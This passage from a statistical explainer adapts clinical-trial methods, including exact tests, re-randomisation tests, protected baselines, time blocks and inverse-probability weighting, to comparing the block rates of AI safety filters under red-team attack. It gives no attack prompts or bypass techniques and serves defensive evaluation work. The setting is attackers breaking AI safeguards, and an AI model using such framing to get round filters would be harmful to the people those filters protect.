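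The ARREST trial shows how much can depend on the guess. It compared standard life support with ECMO, the heart-lung technology from the earlier trials on newborns, in adults whose hearts had stopped. The investigators planned to enrol up to 150 patients in groups of 30, and to stop early if the probability that one treatment was better passed 0.986. They had set this threshold using 10,000 simulated trials that assumed 12% of patients would survive on either treatment. The trial stopped after the first 30 patients, when the probability in favour of ECMO reached 0.9861, but it would have continued if the threshold had been 0.987.

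Tang and colleagues recalculated the error rate for survival rates shared by both treatments, from 2% to 22%, and found that it exceeded 5% for part of that range. This shows that the 5% guarantee depended on a guess about survival, and that the result barely cleared the threshold. The trial's conclusion about ECMO may still be correct.

### Exact tests

When every result is simply a success or a failure, a computer can calculate the false-positive rate without simulation. For a test with n attempts in total and s blocks, the chance of any particular final tally is

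g × p^s × (1 − p)^(n − s)

The factor g is a sum over every sequence of targets and outcomes that leads to that tally. Each term is the probability that the allocation rule would have chosen that sequence's targets. Because g depends on the rule but not on p, the computer needs to calculate it only once. Tang and colleagues needed about 50 minutes on a laptop to calculate Thompson's probabilities for every possible state of a 240-participant trial, and about three minutes for the values of g. Baas and colleagues say the method is now practical for up to 1,000 participants, compared with about 100 before.

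Statisticians use these calculations to build two main kinds of exact test, which keep the false-positive rate at or below 5% whatever the shared success rate is.

An unconditional exact test uses one threshold for all results and sets it for the worst possible value of p. It extends Barnard's 1945 test and does exactly what step 5 of the simulation procedure is meant to do. In the four-attempt design, it gives a perfect lead a p-value of 21.1%, the maximum of the formula above.

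A conditional exact test, which extends Fisher's exact test, sets a separate threshold for each total number of blocks. Once the total is known, p cancels out of the calculation. In the four-attempt design, a perfect lead always comes with three blocks and one break. If the defences are equally good, the break is equally likely to occur on any of the four attempts. If it occurs on either of the first two, the other defence receives both extra attempts and blocks them, which gives it a perfect lead. If it occurs on the third or fourth, both defences blocked their first attempt, so neither has a perfect lead. Half of the tests with three blocks therefore end in a perfect lead, and the conditional p-value is 50%.

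The same result therefore has a p-value of 12.5% if the team calibrates at a block rate of 50%, 21.1% if it guards against the worst rate, and 50% if it compares only tests with the same number of blocks. None of these is near 5%, and no result from four attempts could reach it. Calibrating at a single rate is the least cautious of the three methods here because it gives the lowest p-value, though the differences are much smaller in larger tests.

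Baas and colleagues also introduce a test that combines the two kinds, based on Boschloo's test from 1970. It ranks results by their conditional p-values, then sets one threshold on that ranking for the worst value of p. For allocation rules that treat both defences alike, it detects every difference that the conditional test detects, and sometimes more. In the four-attempt design, it brings the p-value of a perfect lead back down to 21.1%.

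The conditional calculation also helps a team that prefers to simulate. Simulating only at block rates of 70% and 80% can miss a peak in the false-positive rate between them. But if the budget is fixed and both defences have the same constant block rate p, the share of false positives among tests with a given number of blocks does not depend on p. The team can estimate these shares from its simulations, then calculate the false-positive rate for any p by weighting each share by the probability of that number of blocks. In the four-attempt design, the share is one half for three blocks and zero for every other total. Three blocks occur with probability 4p³(1 − p), so the false-positive rate is 2p³(1 − p), which matches the formula given earlier. This method does not work if block rates change during the test.

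### What the guarantee costs in power

A stricter threshold makes real gains harder to detect, though the loss of power can be small. In Tang and colleagues' example, a 240-participant trial must have at least 80% power to detect any difference of 20 percentage points. This requires an even-split stage of 63 participants on each treatment with the conditional exact test and 68 with the unconditional test. The test calibrated at 50% also requires 63, but its false-positive rate can approach 6%, so in this case the conditional test gives a stronger guarantee without a larger even-split stage.

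Which exact test is better depends on how strongly the trial adapts. In the trials of 60, the conditional test had higher average power when the even-split stage took up less than half the trial, and the unconditional test had higher average power when that stage was longer. The unconditional test does badly under strongly adaptive rules because its single threshold must be strict enough for a sharp peak in the error rate, which makes it too strict everywhere else. The conditional test's threshold can vary with the number of successes.

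Exact tests also allow a fair comparison of allocation rules, because every rule has the same limit on false positives. Baas and colleagues compared a moderated form of Thompson sampling, an even split and several rules designed to maximise power. One of these was found by a computer search for the rule with the highest average power, subject to limits on its false-positive rate. The table gives the power of each rule with the exact test that suited it best.

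| Participants | True success rates | Moderated Thompson sampling | Even split | Rule optimised for power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% and 60% | 51.6% | 53.5% | 57.1% |
| 50 | 70% and 90% | 40.2% | 39.1% | 43.8% |
| 250 | 30% and 50% | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.2% |
| 250 | 70% and 85% | 77.3% | 81.7% | 82.3% |

With 250 participants, the optimised rule beats an even split by less than one percentage point, and Thompson sampling does worse than both. A red team with a budget of that size would gain almost no precision by moving its effort. At 50 attempts an optimised rule may be worth using, but power is low unless the difference is large. Baas and colleagues found larger improvements for very small success rates. With 50 participants and true rates of 1% and 20%, power rose from 64% under an even split to about 70%. For a red team, that would mean comparing a defence that almost never breaks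 with one that breaks a fifth of the time, or comparing two defences that are almost equally weak.

These comparisons use fixed budgets and two options. Baas and colleagues expect their conclusions will not carry over to trials with several treatments, where reserving a fixed share of participants for the control probably keeps error rates lower from the start.

### What regulators ask for

Drug regulators' central demand for adaptive designs is that investigators plan the adaptation in advance. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance from 2019, *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics*, defines an adaptive design as one that allows "prospectively planned modifications" based on accumulating data, and it covers what sponsors should submit when a complex design relies on simulation. The FDA regards the same concepts as useful for early and exploratory trials,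 according to *FDA´s Advice for Sponsors of Adaptive Design Clinical Trials*, a trade-press summary. Most red-team tests resemble these trials more closely than they do a final drug trial.

A newer international text goes into more detail about planning. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, endorsed a draft guideline called E20 on 25 June 2025. In the version published as the FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025), sponsors have to specify the following before a confirmatory trial begins:

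- the type of adaptation, and the number and timing of the interim analyses
- the rule they expect to follow when they adapt
- the statistical methods for the interim results and for the final analysis of each estimand
- the steps they will take to protect the trial's integrity.

Sponsors also have to justify using an adaptive design by comparing its power and reliability with those of alternatives, including non-adaptive designs. Where simulations are critical to understanding a design, sponsors should plan, conduct and report them carefully. According to the draft, conventional analysis of an adaptive trial usually produces more false positives and a biased estimate. Changing the sample size in response to the estimated effect, a common adaptation, can more than double the false-positive rate of such an analysis.

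Pharmaceutical companies have complained that sponsors would have to do more to justify an adaptive design than a conventional one (Eglovitch, 2026, *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*). That demand seems reasonable for a red team, because it can usually split its effort evenly and, on the power figures above, seldom loses power by doing so.

E20 was still a draft in mid-2026. The FDA had released it for comment in September 2025, labelled "Not for implementation". In June 2026 the ICH Assembly adopted only one final guideline, an annex on good clinical practice, according to Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026). The Assembly was due to meet again on 17 and 18 November, and RAPS's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon* reports that ICH announced the adoption of a guideline on drug stability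 on 19 November. Anyone who cites E20 as a standard should first check whether ICH has finalised it. Neither E20 nor the FDA's guidance applies to AI testing, so a red team would follow them by choice.

A simulated threshold is valid only for the rule that the team simulated. In E20, ICH generally prefers analysis methods that remain valid if investigators depart from their planned rule. In its example, investigators planned to continue a trial with the more effective of two doses, but the interim data showed an unexpected safety problem with the higher dose. A red team may have equally good reasons to depart from its plan, for instance when it finds a serious flaw and wants to investigate at once.

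### Where the method works for red teams

Simulation suits an automated red team better than it suits most clinical trials, because the allocation rule already exists as code and there are no delayed outcomes or patients who drop out. The team can replace the defences and the judge with a random number generator, leave the rest of the program unchanged and run the test 100,000 times overnight. The attacks must be stable, meaning that each attempt starts afresh and has the same chance of success throughout the test. If attempts are also independent, an exact test is better because it has no simulation error.

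Attempts on the same goal tend to succeed or fail together, so they are not independent. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a defence either always or never blocks attacks on a given goal. The team picks ten goals at random for A and another ten for B, and makes ten attempts at each goal. It then has 100 results for each defence, but only ten of them are independent. If each defence blocks attacks on 67.5% of all possible goals, an ordinary test that treats the 200 attempts as independent finds a false difference about half the time, even when the attempts are split equally between A and B. A simulation that also treats them as independent would not reveal the problem. The team has to give each simulated goal its own block rate, based on earlier tests, and try several degrees of clustering.

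The simulation is much less dependable when attackers learn during the test. The team can simulate falling block rates, but it has to guess how far and how fast they will fall. A similar problem arises in clinical trials, where the cut-off that Villar and colleagues set assuming no drift failed badly once success rates rose.

A threshold that guards against the worst plausible drift may be too high for any real gain to reach. In the earlier example of a team that chases breaks while attackers improve, the early leader's false lead averaged 23 points. To make false positives rare, the team would have to set its threshold well above 23 points, and it would then almost always miss the running example's true gain of 15 points.

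When what attackers learn applies to only one defence, the team must also decide what "no difference" means. Two filters might start with the same block rate but become easier to break at different speeds as attackers practise on them. The simulation needs a learning curve for each filter, but those curves are part of what the test is supposed to discover. The team can still use simulation to find out which assumptions its conclusion depends on. It should report the range of thresholds that different learning curves produce, and should not claim a 5% error rate based on a single curve.

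The method fails when testers choose targets by judgement and keep no record of their reasons, because the simulation needs an explicit rule for choosing targets. A team could simulate a few plausible rules, such as staying with a defence until it has held for twenty attempts, but the testers may have followed a rule that produces false positives more often than any of these. A log of which defence received each attempt does not solve this, because it shows only what the testers did after the results they saw, not what they would have done after different results.

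## Replaying the random allocation

Unlike calibration by simulation, the re-randomisation test, another correction from clinical trials, does not require a guess about how block rates change during red-teaming. The team keeps the recorded verdicts in their original order and re-runs only the random choice of targets. It can do this without knowing how fast the attackers improved, because it knows exactly how its program picked each target.

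### The procedure

1. Before the test, choose a measure of the gap, such as A's block rate minus B's.
2. After the test, keep the list of blocks and breaks in its original order and set aside the record of which defence received each attempt.
3. Run the allocation rule again from the start. It draws a new first target, treats the first recorded verdict as that target's result, updates its odds and draws the second target, and so on to the end of the list.
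4. Calculate the gap for the new targets.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 thousands of times. The p-value is the share of replays with a gap at least as large as the real one.

A test with four attempts is small enough to work out exactly. Suppose a coin flip picks the first target. After a block, the next attempt stays on the same defence with probability 3/4, and after a break it switches with probability 3/4. The targets are A, A, A, B, and the results are block, block, block, break. Defence A has therefore blocked all three attempts against it, while B has failed to block its only one.

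If the defences are identical, the first three attacks would have failed against either one and the fourth would have succeeded. A therefore gets a perfect lead only if the rule picks A, A, A, B again. The coin picks A first with probability 1/2. After each blocked attack, the rule stays on A with probability 3/4 and switches to B with probability 1/4. The sequence needs two stays and then a switch, so its probability is 1/2 × 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 9/128, which gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.070.

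| A's lead in the replay | Chance under the actual rule | Chance under independent fair coins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 9/128 (7.0%) | 1/16 (6.3%) |
| 50 points | 13/128 (10.2%) | 3/16 (18.8%) |
| 33 points | 15/128 (11.7%) | 3/16 (18.8%) |
| No lead, because one defence is never attacked | 54/128 (42.2%) | 2/16 (12.5%) |

Each lead is as likely for B as for A. The team has to decide in advance how to count replays that never attack one of the defences, and here they count as no lead.

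Replaying fair coin tosses instead of the actual rule barely changes this p-value, but it can change others a great deal. In the ECMO study by Bartlett and colleagues, the only one of the ten randomised infants to die was the second, who received conventional care. With those outcomes fixed, survival is 100% on ECMO and 0% on conventional care only if the second infant alone is assigned to conventional care. The urn makes that assignment with probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/11, which is 1/22 or 4.5%. With ten fair coin tosses, the probability is 1 in 1,024. The urn's p-value rises to 6.4% if the test counts survivors on ECMO instead of comparing survival rates.

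Longer tests have too many possible target sequences to list, so the team samples them. Simon and Simon used 500 replays for each simulated trial. With 500 replays, the estimate of a true 5% p-value will usually fall between 3% and 7%, so a team with a borderline result should run many more. This is rarely a burden, since *On the use of randomization tests following adaptive designs* finds that sampled replays are very accurate and take little computing time.

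### Why shared drift does no harm

Simon and Simon prove that the test keeps false positives at or below the chosen level under two conditions:

- Given everything that has happened so far, the next result does not depend on which defence receives the attempt. This is the null hypothesis.
- Given the earlier results, the next result does not depend on which defences received the earlier attempts.

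Under these conditions, the probability of a complete test record splits into two parts:

P(results and targets) = P(results) × π₁ × π₂ × … × πₙ

Here πᵢ is the rule's probability of picking the i-th target, given the earlier targets and results. Drift affects only P(results), which is the same for every replay of a given list. Once the results are fixed, the probability of each target sequence is the product of the πs, all of which the team knows. The real targets are therefore one more draw from the distribution that the replays sample, so their gap falls in the top 5% at most 5% of the time. This holds for a trend of any shape.

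The team can also hold other recorded facts fixed, such as the attack goal and the tester, if they did not depend on earlier targets. If the team ran attacks in parallel, each replayed choice may use only the verdicts that had arrived when the original choice was made.

In Simon and Simon's simulations of 50-patient trials with a steep trend, a standard test favoured the new treatment in 20.5% of trials and the replay test did so in 5.0%. Without the trend, the replay test's rate was 4.9%.

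Results may also depend on one another. For example, attempts on the same goal may tend to fail together. A simulation used to set the threshold has to model this clustering, but a replay preserves it automatically if the team randomised each attempt separately. If the team assigned whole goals to defences, the replay has to reassign whole goals.

The null hypothesis requires each attack to have the same result whichever filter receives it, so two filters with the same average block rate but different weak spots do not satisfy it. Liu and Zhong (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments*, explain that a null hypothesis about averages does not determine what would have happened under other assignments, so the exact guarantee no longer applies. For the designs they study, they recover an approximate guarantee in large samples by dividing the gap by its standard error and recalculating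 both in every replay.

### The cost in power

Villar and colleagues applied the replay test to their most aggressive rule, the forward-looking Gittins index. The false-positive rates below come from trials of 100 patients with two equally good treatments, and the power figures from trials of 150 patients with initial success rates of 30% and 70%.

| Rise in success rates during the trial | False positives, replay test | Power, replay test | Power, adjusted Fisher test |
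|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 60.6% | 80.9% |
| 8 points | 4.8% | 60.8% | 89.7% |
| 16 points | 4.5% | 60.2% | 95.2% |
| 24 points | 4.5% | 58.5% | 98.0% |

The first row gives the fair comparison because both tests control false positives there, and the replay test has about 20 percentage points less power than the Fisher test. In the other rows, the Fisher test detects more differences partly because drift exaggerates them.

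Villar and colleagues report that assigning each patient by a fair coin did better than both options, with 99% power in the same setting. Their adaptive rule had 38 points less power, but it gave about 87% of patients the better treatment. A red team that only wants to compare two defences would lose that power without any benefit.

Milder allocation rules lose less power. Simon and Simon set the treatment effect so that a trial with equal randomisation would detect it 90% of the time. With adaptive allocation and the replay test, power was 76% in trials of 50 patients and 85% in trials of 100. Limiting the allocation probabilities to between one third and two thirds raised power to 82% in the trials of 50 and left it unchanged in the trials of 100. A modest trend lowered power by one to three percentage points.

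The replay test also does not correct the bias in the measured gap, because it produces only a p-value. *Randomization Tests for Adaptively Collected Data* (Nair and Janson, 2023) shows how to turn such tests into confidence intervals when a treatment shifts a numerical outcome up or down by a constant, but an outcome that is either a block or a break cannot be shifted in that way.

Studies in the wider literature evaluate tests more often than estimates. Song, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, reviewed 36 studies and found no agreement on a single correction. Where the measure was relevant, 23 of 32 studies calculated a false-positive rate, but only 8 of 35 calculated the bias of the estimate.

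### A test based on the allocation probabilities

If an allocation rule favours the defence that is doing better, its allocation probabilities are evidence about which defence is stronger. *A novel statistical test for treatment differences in clinical trials* (Barnett, Villar and colleagues) builds a test on this idea for the Gittins rule, and *Efficient Inference Without Trading-off Regret in Bandits* (Deliu, Williams and Villar, 2021) extends it to Thompson sampling. The test counts the steps at which the new treatment's allocation probability was above one half, and a high enough count is taken to show that the treatment is better.

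*Operationalizing Allocation Probability Tests* (Zetterstrom, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) improves the test by adding the probability that would have applied to the next patient, had there been one. In the four-attempt example, A's probability was 3/4 at the second, third and fourth attempts. A replay matches that record whenever its first three targets are all A, which has probability 9/32, or 28%. The record does not yet reflect the fourth result, B's break, after which the rule would have favoured A for a fifth attempt. Including that step lowers the p-value to 9/128, the same as before.

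The count is still a crude measure, because it treats a probability of 51% like one of 99%. Zetterstrom and colleagues compared the versions on a simulated trial of 121 surgical patients, with success rates of 70% and 90% and false positives held to 5%. The most powerful version ignored the count and used only the final probability. Under Thompson sampling, this is Thompson's P at the end of the test, the measure that Tang and colleagues calibrated.

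| Allocation | Power, original count | Power, final probability | Power, Fisher test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 22.0% | 67.4% | About 59% |
| Milder Thompson sampling | 26.6% | 82.5% | 79.4% |
| Even split | Not applicable | Not applicable | 88.5% |

Zetterstrom and colleagues suggest the allocation-probability test as a more powerful alternative to replaying the allocation. But its threshold normally comes from simulation, and for yes-or-no outcomes it depends on the assumed success rate. They also limit their recommendations to trials without time trends, so the recommendations don't cover most tests with attackers who learn. A red team can still use an allocation probability as its measure in step 1 of the replay procedure. The replays then protect against shared drift, though the test will probably have less power than the table shows.

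### What the team has to randomise and record

The less random the allocation rule, the less informative the replay test. Under the original play-the-winner rule, only the first target is random. Any list of results then allows just two target sequences, the second being the first with the targets swapped, so the one-sided p-value can never be below 50%. A rule that always attacks the leader also has little randomness if it settles only ties by coin toss. If it settles ties in a fixed order, every replay is identical to the real test and the p-value is always 100%.

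Nair and Janson test data from deterministic rules by shuffling the order of the attempts as well as the targets, and weighting each shuffled record by how likely the rule was to produce it. The method is exact, but it assumes that an early attempt could equally well have come late. It therefore fails under drift, which is the main reason for a red team to use a replay test. A related test in the same paper shuffles complete attempts, and the team could use it to check whether block rates changed over time.

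Thompson sampling always gives each defence some chance of selection, but that chance can become tiny. A replay then rarely selects any defence other than the leading one, which reduces the test's power. Setting a minimum probability for each defence, as in Simon and Simon's simulations, makes replays select the other defences more often.

The team also needs the exact rule and a log of the probability it used at each step, not just a record of the chosen targets. Human choices are the main obstacle. In the Gray Swan competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, nobody knows how likely a given player would have been to switch models after a different result, so nobody can replay those choices.

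If one judge steered the attacks and another scored them, the team should keep both sets of verdicts fixed when replaying. They apply the allocation rule to the steering judge's verdicts and calculate the final gap from the scoring judge's. Replaying does not correct for a judge that misreads one defence more often than the other.

### When attackers learn

Attackers' learning does not invalidate the test if it carries over fully between defences. Suppose a break teaches the attackers a trick that works equally well on A and B. Later results then depend on when the break happened, but not on which defence broke. The replay keeps the break in its original place, so the attackers would have learned the same trick at the same time under any other allocation. Simon and Simon's second condition allows this, because it lets the next result depend on earlier results in any way.

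This requires that attacks transfer well and that attackers learn as much from one defence as from the other. If one filter explains each refusal and the other returns a blank response, attackers learn more from attempts on the first, so later results depend on how many attempts it received. Attackers must also not try harder against one defence because they know which it is. Hiding the defences' names helps, although attackers may recognise a filter by its replies.

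The condition fails when attackers learn about one defence by attacking it. Suppose attempt 150 breaks A after 100 earlier attempts on it. If the rule had sent most of those 100 attempts to B, the attackers would have known less about A and sent a different attack. That attack might have failed, but the replay still records a break.

Simon and Simon tested one violation of their condition, in which patients' outcomes rose with the current probability of receiving the new treatment. The false-positive rate was 6.4% in 1,000 simulated trials, and they concluded that the bias was not large. With so few trials, that rate is barely distinguishable from 5%. The result is also weak reassurance for red teams, because their attackers can build up far more experience with one defence than with another.

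In the earlier example, two identical defences each become easier to break with every attempt they receive. If a weighted coin sends each of 200 attempts to A with probability 70%, whatever the results, A's measured block rate is about 12 points lower than B's on average. By a normal approximation, a two-sided replay test at the 5% level then gives a false positive a little over a third of the time, even though the team randomised every attempt and logged every probability. With a fair coin, the false-positive rate is about 6%, because the two defences usually receive similar numbers of attempts.

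When attackers' learning may be specific to one defence, a significant result could mean either that the defences differ or that the attackers had more practice against one of them. The replay shows only that the choice of targets affected the results somehow.

Liu and Zhong deal with a version of this problem in experiments that switch a whole system between two treatments, such as when a ride-hailing service alternates between two fares. After a switch, the old fare may still affect where drivers are. If that effect lasts at most a known number of periods, the experimenters can discard that many periods from the start of each stretch under one treatment, then replay the assignment of whole stretches. They can also test whether effects last longer than they assumed.

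The method would suit an automated attacker that remembers only its last ten attempts. A team could divide 200 attempts into five blocks of 40, choose each block's target by coin flip and discard the first ten attempts in each block. This leaves 150 usable attempts but only five random choices, so a one-sided p-value cannot fall below 1/32, or about 3%. Ten blocks of 20 would lower that limit to 1/1,024 but leave only 100 usable attempts. Human testers and attackers trained throughout the test may never forget what they learned about a defence, in which case no number of discarded attempts is enough.

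## Protected baselines, time blocks and shared attacks

Replaying the allocation gives a valid p-value under shared drift, but it loses statistical power and does not correct the measured gap. A team can avoid much of the problem by limiting in advance how much effort it will shift, and by comparing defences only where they faced the same conditions.

### Protecting the baseline

A protected baseline receives a guaranteed share of the attempts throughout the test, while the team shifts the rest among the candidate defences. This only makes sense with three or more defences, including the baseline. With two, holding the baseline at half the attempts leaves half for the other defence, which is an even split.

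Villar and colleagues found that drift did not raise the false-positive rate in three-treatment trials that kept the control's share at or above one third, its share under equal randomisation. Protecting the control's share also improved power. The figures below come from trials of 200 patients in which one new treatment was better and the mix of patients improved over time. The analysis adjusted for the patient characteristic that was changing.

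| Allocation | Power | Average number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 69.5% | 117 |
| Forward-looking Gittins index | 36.7% | 135 |
| The same index with a protected control | 77.2% | 126 |

The unprotected rule treats patients best but leaves too few on the control to show that the winner is better. *Comparison of methods for control allocation in multiple arm studies* (Viele, Broglio and colleagues, 2020) found the same weakness without any drift. The study simulated eight designs for a trial with 228 patients, three new treatments and a control. The adaptive design that let the control's share shrink had the lowest power. It measured the winner's success rate more accurately than any other design, but measured the winner's advantage over the control less accurately. Similarly, a red team that runs too few attacks against its baseline would have a good estimate of the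 new filter's block rate but a poor estimate of the improvement over the baseline.

The other four adaptive designs all had more power than any of the fixed ones. Of the best two, one gave the control a constant 40% of patients and the other matched the control's share to that of the leading treatment. Viele and colleagues suggest that the constant 40% might be preferable because it is simpler to describe. With a fixed split between a control and three new treatments, power is highest when the control gets √3 times as many patients as each treatment, or about 37% of the total.

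However, a protected baseline does not remove drift from every comparison. Suppose baseline A and candidates B and C are identical, and all three block 80% of attempts in the first half of a test and 40% in the second. The team sends 50 attempts to each in the first half. In the second half, it has another 150 attempts to allocate and favours B.

| Second-half attempts on A, B and C | B's false gap over A | C's false gap over A |
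|---|---|---|
| 10, 130, 10 (no protection) | −22 points | 0 |
| 50, 90, 10 (A keeps a third) | −6 points | +13 points |
| 70, 70, 10 (A matches the leader) | 0 | +17 points |

Protecting the baseline corrects its comparison with the favoured candidate. However, the abandoned candidate now looks better than the baseline because it mostly faced unpractised attackers. The early bad luck that led the team to abandon it would offset a few points of this apparent advantage. Villar and colleagues concluded that a protected control makes a special test unnecessary, but they did not simulate a steady fall in treatment success rates. When those rates rise, an abandoned treatment looks worse than the control, so nobody claims a gain for it. A red team whose attackers improve needs a further correction before it draws conclusions about the candidates it dropped.

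### Minimum shares

With only two defences, a team that still wants to adapt can set a minimum probability that each defence receives the next attempt. This limits how much the defences can differ in their mix of early and late attempts. In the earlier drift example, two identical defences appeared 19 points apart because one received only 10% of the late attempts. A minimum of 20% would cut the false gap to 13 points, and one third would cut it to 7.

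A minimum share is useful mainly because the corrections below all need some attempts on every defence in every part of the test. It does not correct anything by itself, since even 7 points is half the gain in the running example.

### Comparing within time blocks

A block design divides the test into stretches and changes the split of attempts only between them. The team then compares the defences inside each block and averages the results. Chandereng and Chappell (2019), in *Robust Blocked Response-Adaptive Randomization Designs*, give the estimate as

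gap = w₁ × (gap in block 1) + w₂ × (gap in block 2) + …

where each weight is proportional to a × b / (a + b), for a block with a attempts on A and b on B, and the weights add up to one. Blocks with a more even split count for more, because they measure the gap more precisely.

In the drift example, each half of the test is a block. The two defences stop the same share of attacks within each half, so the weighted gap is zero and the false 19-point difference disappears. The same calculation gives the correct 15-point advantage for the new filter that was 15 points better in both halves but appeared 4 points worse when the team pooled its results. The team does not need to know how fast the attackers improved. Drift within a block does not bias the comparison either, provided the order of targets within the block is random.

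The correction reduces precision. The first half, with 50 attempts on each defence, contributes 25 to the sum of a × b / (a + b), and the second, with 90 and 10, contributes 9, for a total of 34. An even split of all 200 attempts would give 50. The stratified comparison is therefore about as precise as an evenly split test of 136 attempts, and the team would need about 294 attempts to match an even split of 200.

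Very small blocks waste even more, because a block in which one defence receives no attempts cannot be used to estimate the gap. If each attempt has a 10% chance of going to the neglected defence, 35% of ten-attempt blocks will contain no attempts on it, compared with 1.5% of forty-attempt blocks.

Chandereng and Chappell simulated 200-patient trials divided into 1 to 200 blocks. With the mild square-root rule, the stratified test kept false positives at the nominal level when there was no drift. With the Thall and Wathen version of Thompson sampling, designs with 4 to 20 blocks produced too many false positives, and a fixed even split had the most power. Stratifying removes the effect of drift, but a team that uses an aggressive rule still has to calibrate its threshold or replay the allocation.

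A small bias can also remain in the gap. If a large early lead makes the next block more lopsided, that block gets less weight, so a lucky lead keeps more of its influence. Fixing the weights in advance prevents this. With equal weights on the two halves of the drift example, the comparison would be about as precise as an evenly split test of 106 attempts.

The choice of weights matters more if the true gap changes during the test. Bofill Roig, Glimm and colleagues (2026), in *Estimands and estimation in trials with time trends*, show that different weights then estimate different quantities. Suppose the new filter is 20 points better against unpractised attackers and 5 points better against practised ones. With the split from the drift example, the precision weights give an average gain of 16 points, equal weights give 12.5, and the last block alone gives 5. A developer who expects determined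 attackers probably wants the estimate from the last block, although it is based on the fewest attempts.

Blocks help less when attackers learn about one defence by attacking it. In the earlier example of such learning, the pooled results showed a false gap of 12 points. Blocking reduces that gap to about 3, because most of the block estimate's weight falls on the first half, when the attackers had practised equally on both defences. The error would be larger with several lopsided blocks.

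### A baseline from an earlier test

Developers often test a new filter months after the old one and compare the results. Platform trials, in which treatments join and leave a long-running study with a shared control group, raise the same problem. *On model-based time trend adjustments in platform trials with non-concurrent controls* distinguishes concurrent controls, who joined while the new treatment was available, from non-concurrent controls, who joined earlier.

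Suppose a baseline blocked 80% of 100 attempts in spring and, after attackers improved, 40% of 50 attempts in autumn. A new filter of the same strength also blocks 40% of 50 attempts in autumn. Pooling the baseline's results from both seasons gives a block rate of 67%, so the new filter looks 27 points worse. Comparing only the autumn attempts gives the correct gap of zero.

Old data can still help if the team attacked another defence in both periods. Suppose defence D's block rate fell from 70% in spring to 30% in autumn. If the baseline fell by the same 40 points, from 80%, its autumn rate should be 40%, and the team can combine this indirect estimate with the direct one. Regression models for platform trials use the same principle. They assume that time affects every treatment equally, which is false if the attackers learned a trick that works only on D. Without a defence attacked in both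 periods, the spring attempts on the baseline add no information about the autumn gap to a model that estimates a separate level for each period.

According to *Treatment-control comparisons in platform trials including non-concurrent controls* (2024), old controls can increase power and reduce the number of patients needed, but they can also introduce bias when outcomes change over time. *On the inclusion of non-concurrent controls in platform trials* (2025) examines a further bias caused by adaptation. When investigators check the first treatment's results partway through and may stop that treatment, the estimate for a second treatment that joins later can be biased, even if the model adjusts for time. A corrected estimator removes much of this bias and still has more power than an analysis of concurrent controls alone. A red team that drops D after a poor start would need a similar correction.

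The FDA's draft *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (June 2026) advises that the main comparison should generally include only control patients who could have received the new drug. It allows exceptions in rare circumstances, such as when a disease is too uncommon for a trial to recruit enough concurrent controls. Sponsors should agree any exception with the agency before the trial starts, so that nobody decides to use older data after seeing how the control group performed.

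A red team can usually attack the old filter again, so it has less reason than a rare-disease trial to reuse old baseline results. The exceptions are when the provider has withdrawn the baseline or when the test depends on expensive human experts.

### Weighting by the allocation probabilities

When the split changes too often for blocks, the team can weight individual results instead. The FDA draft lists this as an alternative to stratifying when the randomisation ratio changes. The inverse-probability estimate of B's block rate is

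(1/T) × the sum of yₜ/eₜ over all attempts sent to B

Here T is the total number of attempts on both defences, yₜ is 1 if the defence blocked attempt t and 0 if the attempt broke it, and eₜ is the probability the rule assigned to B just before attempt t.

Suppose B has a 10% chance of receiving the next attempt. If B receives it and blocks it, the block counts ten times. On average, the attempt contributes 0.1 × 10 × p = p, where p is B's true block rate. The same holds for every attempt, so the average over all T attempts is also p. The team divides by T, which it fixed in advance. The ordinary block rate is biased because it divides by the number of attempts on B, which depends on earlier results.

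Weighting also corrects for shared drift, because each attempt represents all the attempts that the team might have sent at that moment. The estimates for both defences therefore average the true rates over the whole test, and in the drift example both come to 60%.

The weights make a defence's estimate unreliable when the rule rarely selects that defence. In a test of 200 attempts, one blocked attack recorded when B had a 50% chance of selection adds 1 percentage point to B's estimated block rate. At a 10% chance it adds 5 points, and at 1% it adds 50. B's estimate then depends mostly on whether a rare attempt occurred, and it can exceed 100%. If the probability reaches zero, weighting cannot make up for the missing attempts.

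Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues (2019), in *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments*, show the trade-off in a two-stage experiment that splits its first half evenly and then gives the leader 90% of the second. With 200 attempts and two defences that both block 67.5%, the ordinary block rates would be about 0.9 points too low on average. Weighting removes that bias, but it raises the standard deviation of the trailing defence's rate from 6 points to about 13, so it adds much more error than it removes. Starting from a good guess at the block rate and weighting only the departures from it reduces the 13 points to about 8.

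The weighted estimate is precise for a defence that happened to lead early and very imprecise for one that happened to trail. Over many repetitions, its errors mix these two cases and do not follow the normal curve that ordinary confidence intervals require. Hadad and colleagues therefore add weights that reduce the influence of attempts made when the selection probability was low. This introduces a small bias that vanishes in large samples, and makes ordinary intervals approximately valid again. Their proof assumes constant block rates. If attackers improve, the extra weights can emphasise different parts of the test for each defence and bring some of the drift back into the comparison.

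A few large blocks are usually the better choice for a red team with two defences and a small budget. Blocking and weighting both require a record of how the team divided its effort, and weighting also requires the exact allocation probability at every step.

### Sending the same attack to every defence

A red team can reuse attacks, so it can send each one to every defence and compare the results attack by attack. Each defence then faces the same effort, and if the attackers improve, they improve against all the defences at once.

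Suppose the team in the running example writes 100 attacks and sends each to both filters, using 200 attempts as before.

| | B blocks the attack | The attack breaks B |
|---|---|---|
| A blocks the attack | 55 | 5 |
| The attack breaks A | 20 | 20 |

The attack success rates are still 40% and 25%. The 75 attacks that had the same result on both filters provide no evidence about which is stronger. Of the other 25, 20 got past only filter A and 5 got past only filter B. If the filters were equally strong, each of these 25 attacks would be equally likely to get past either one, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would occur about 0.4% of the time. With the same success rates from 200 separate attacks, the corresponding probability was about 3%.

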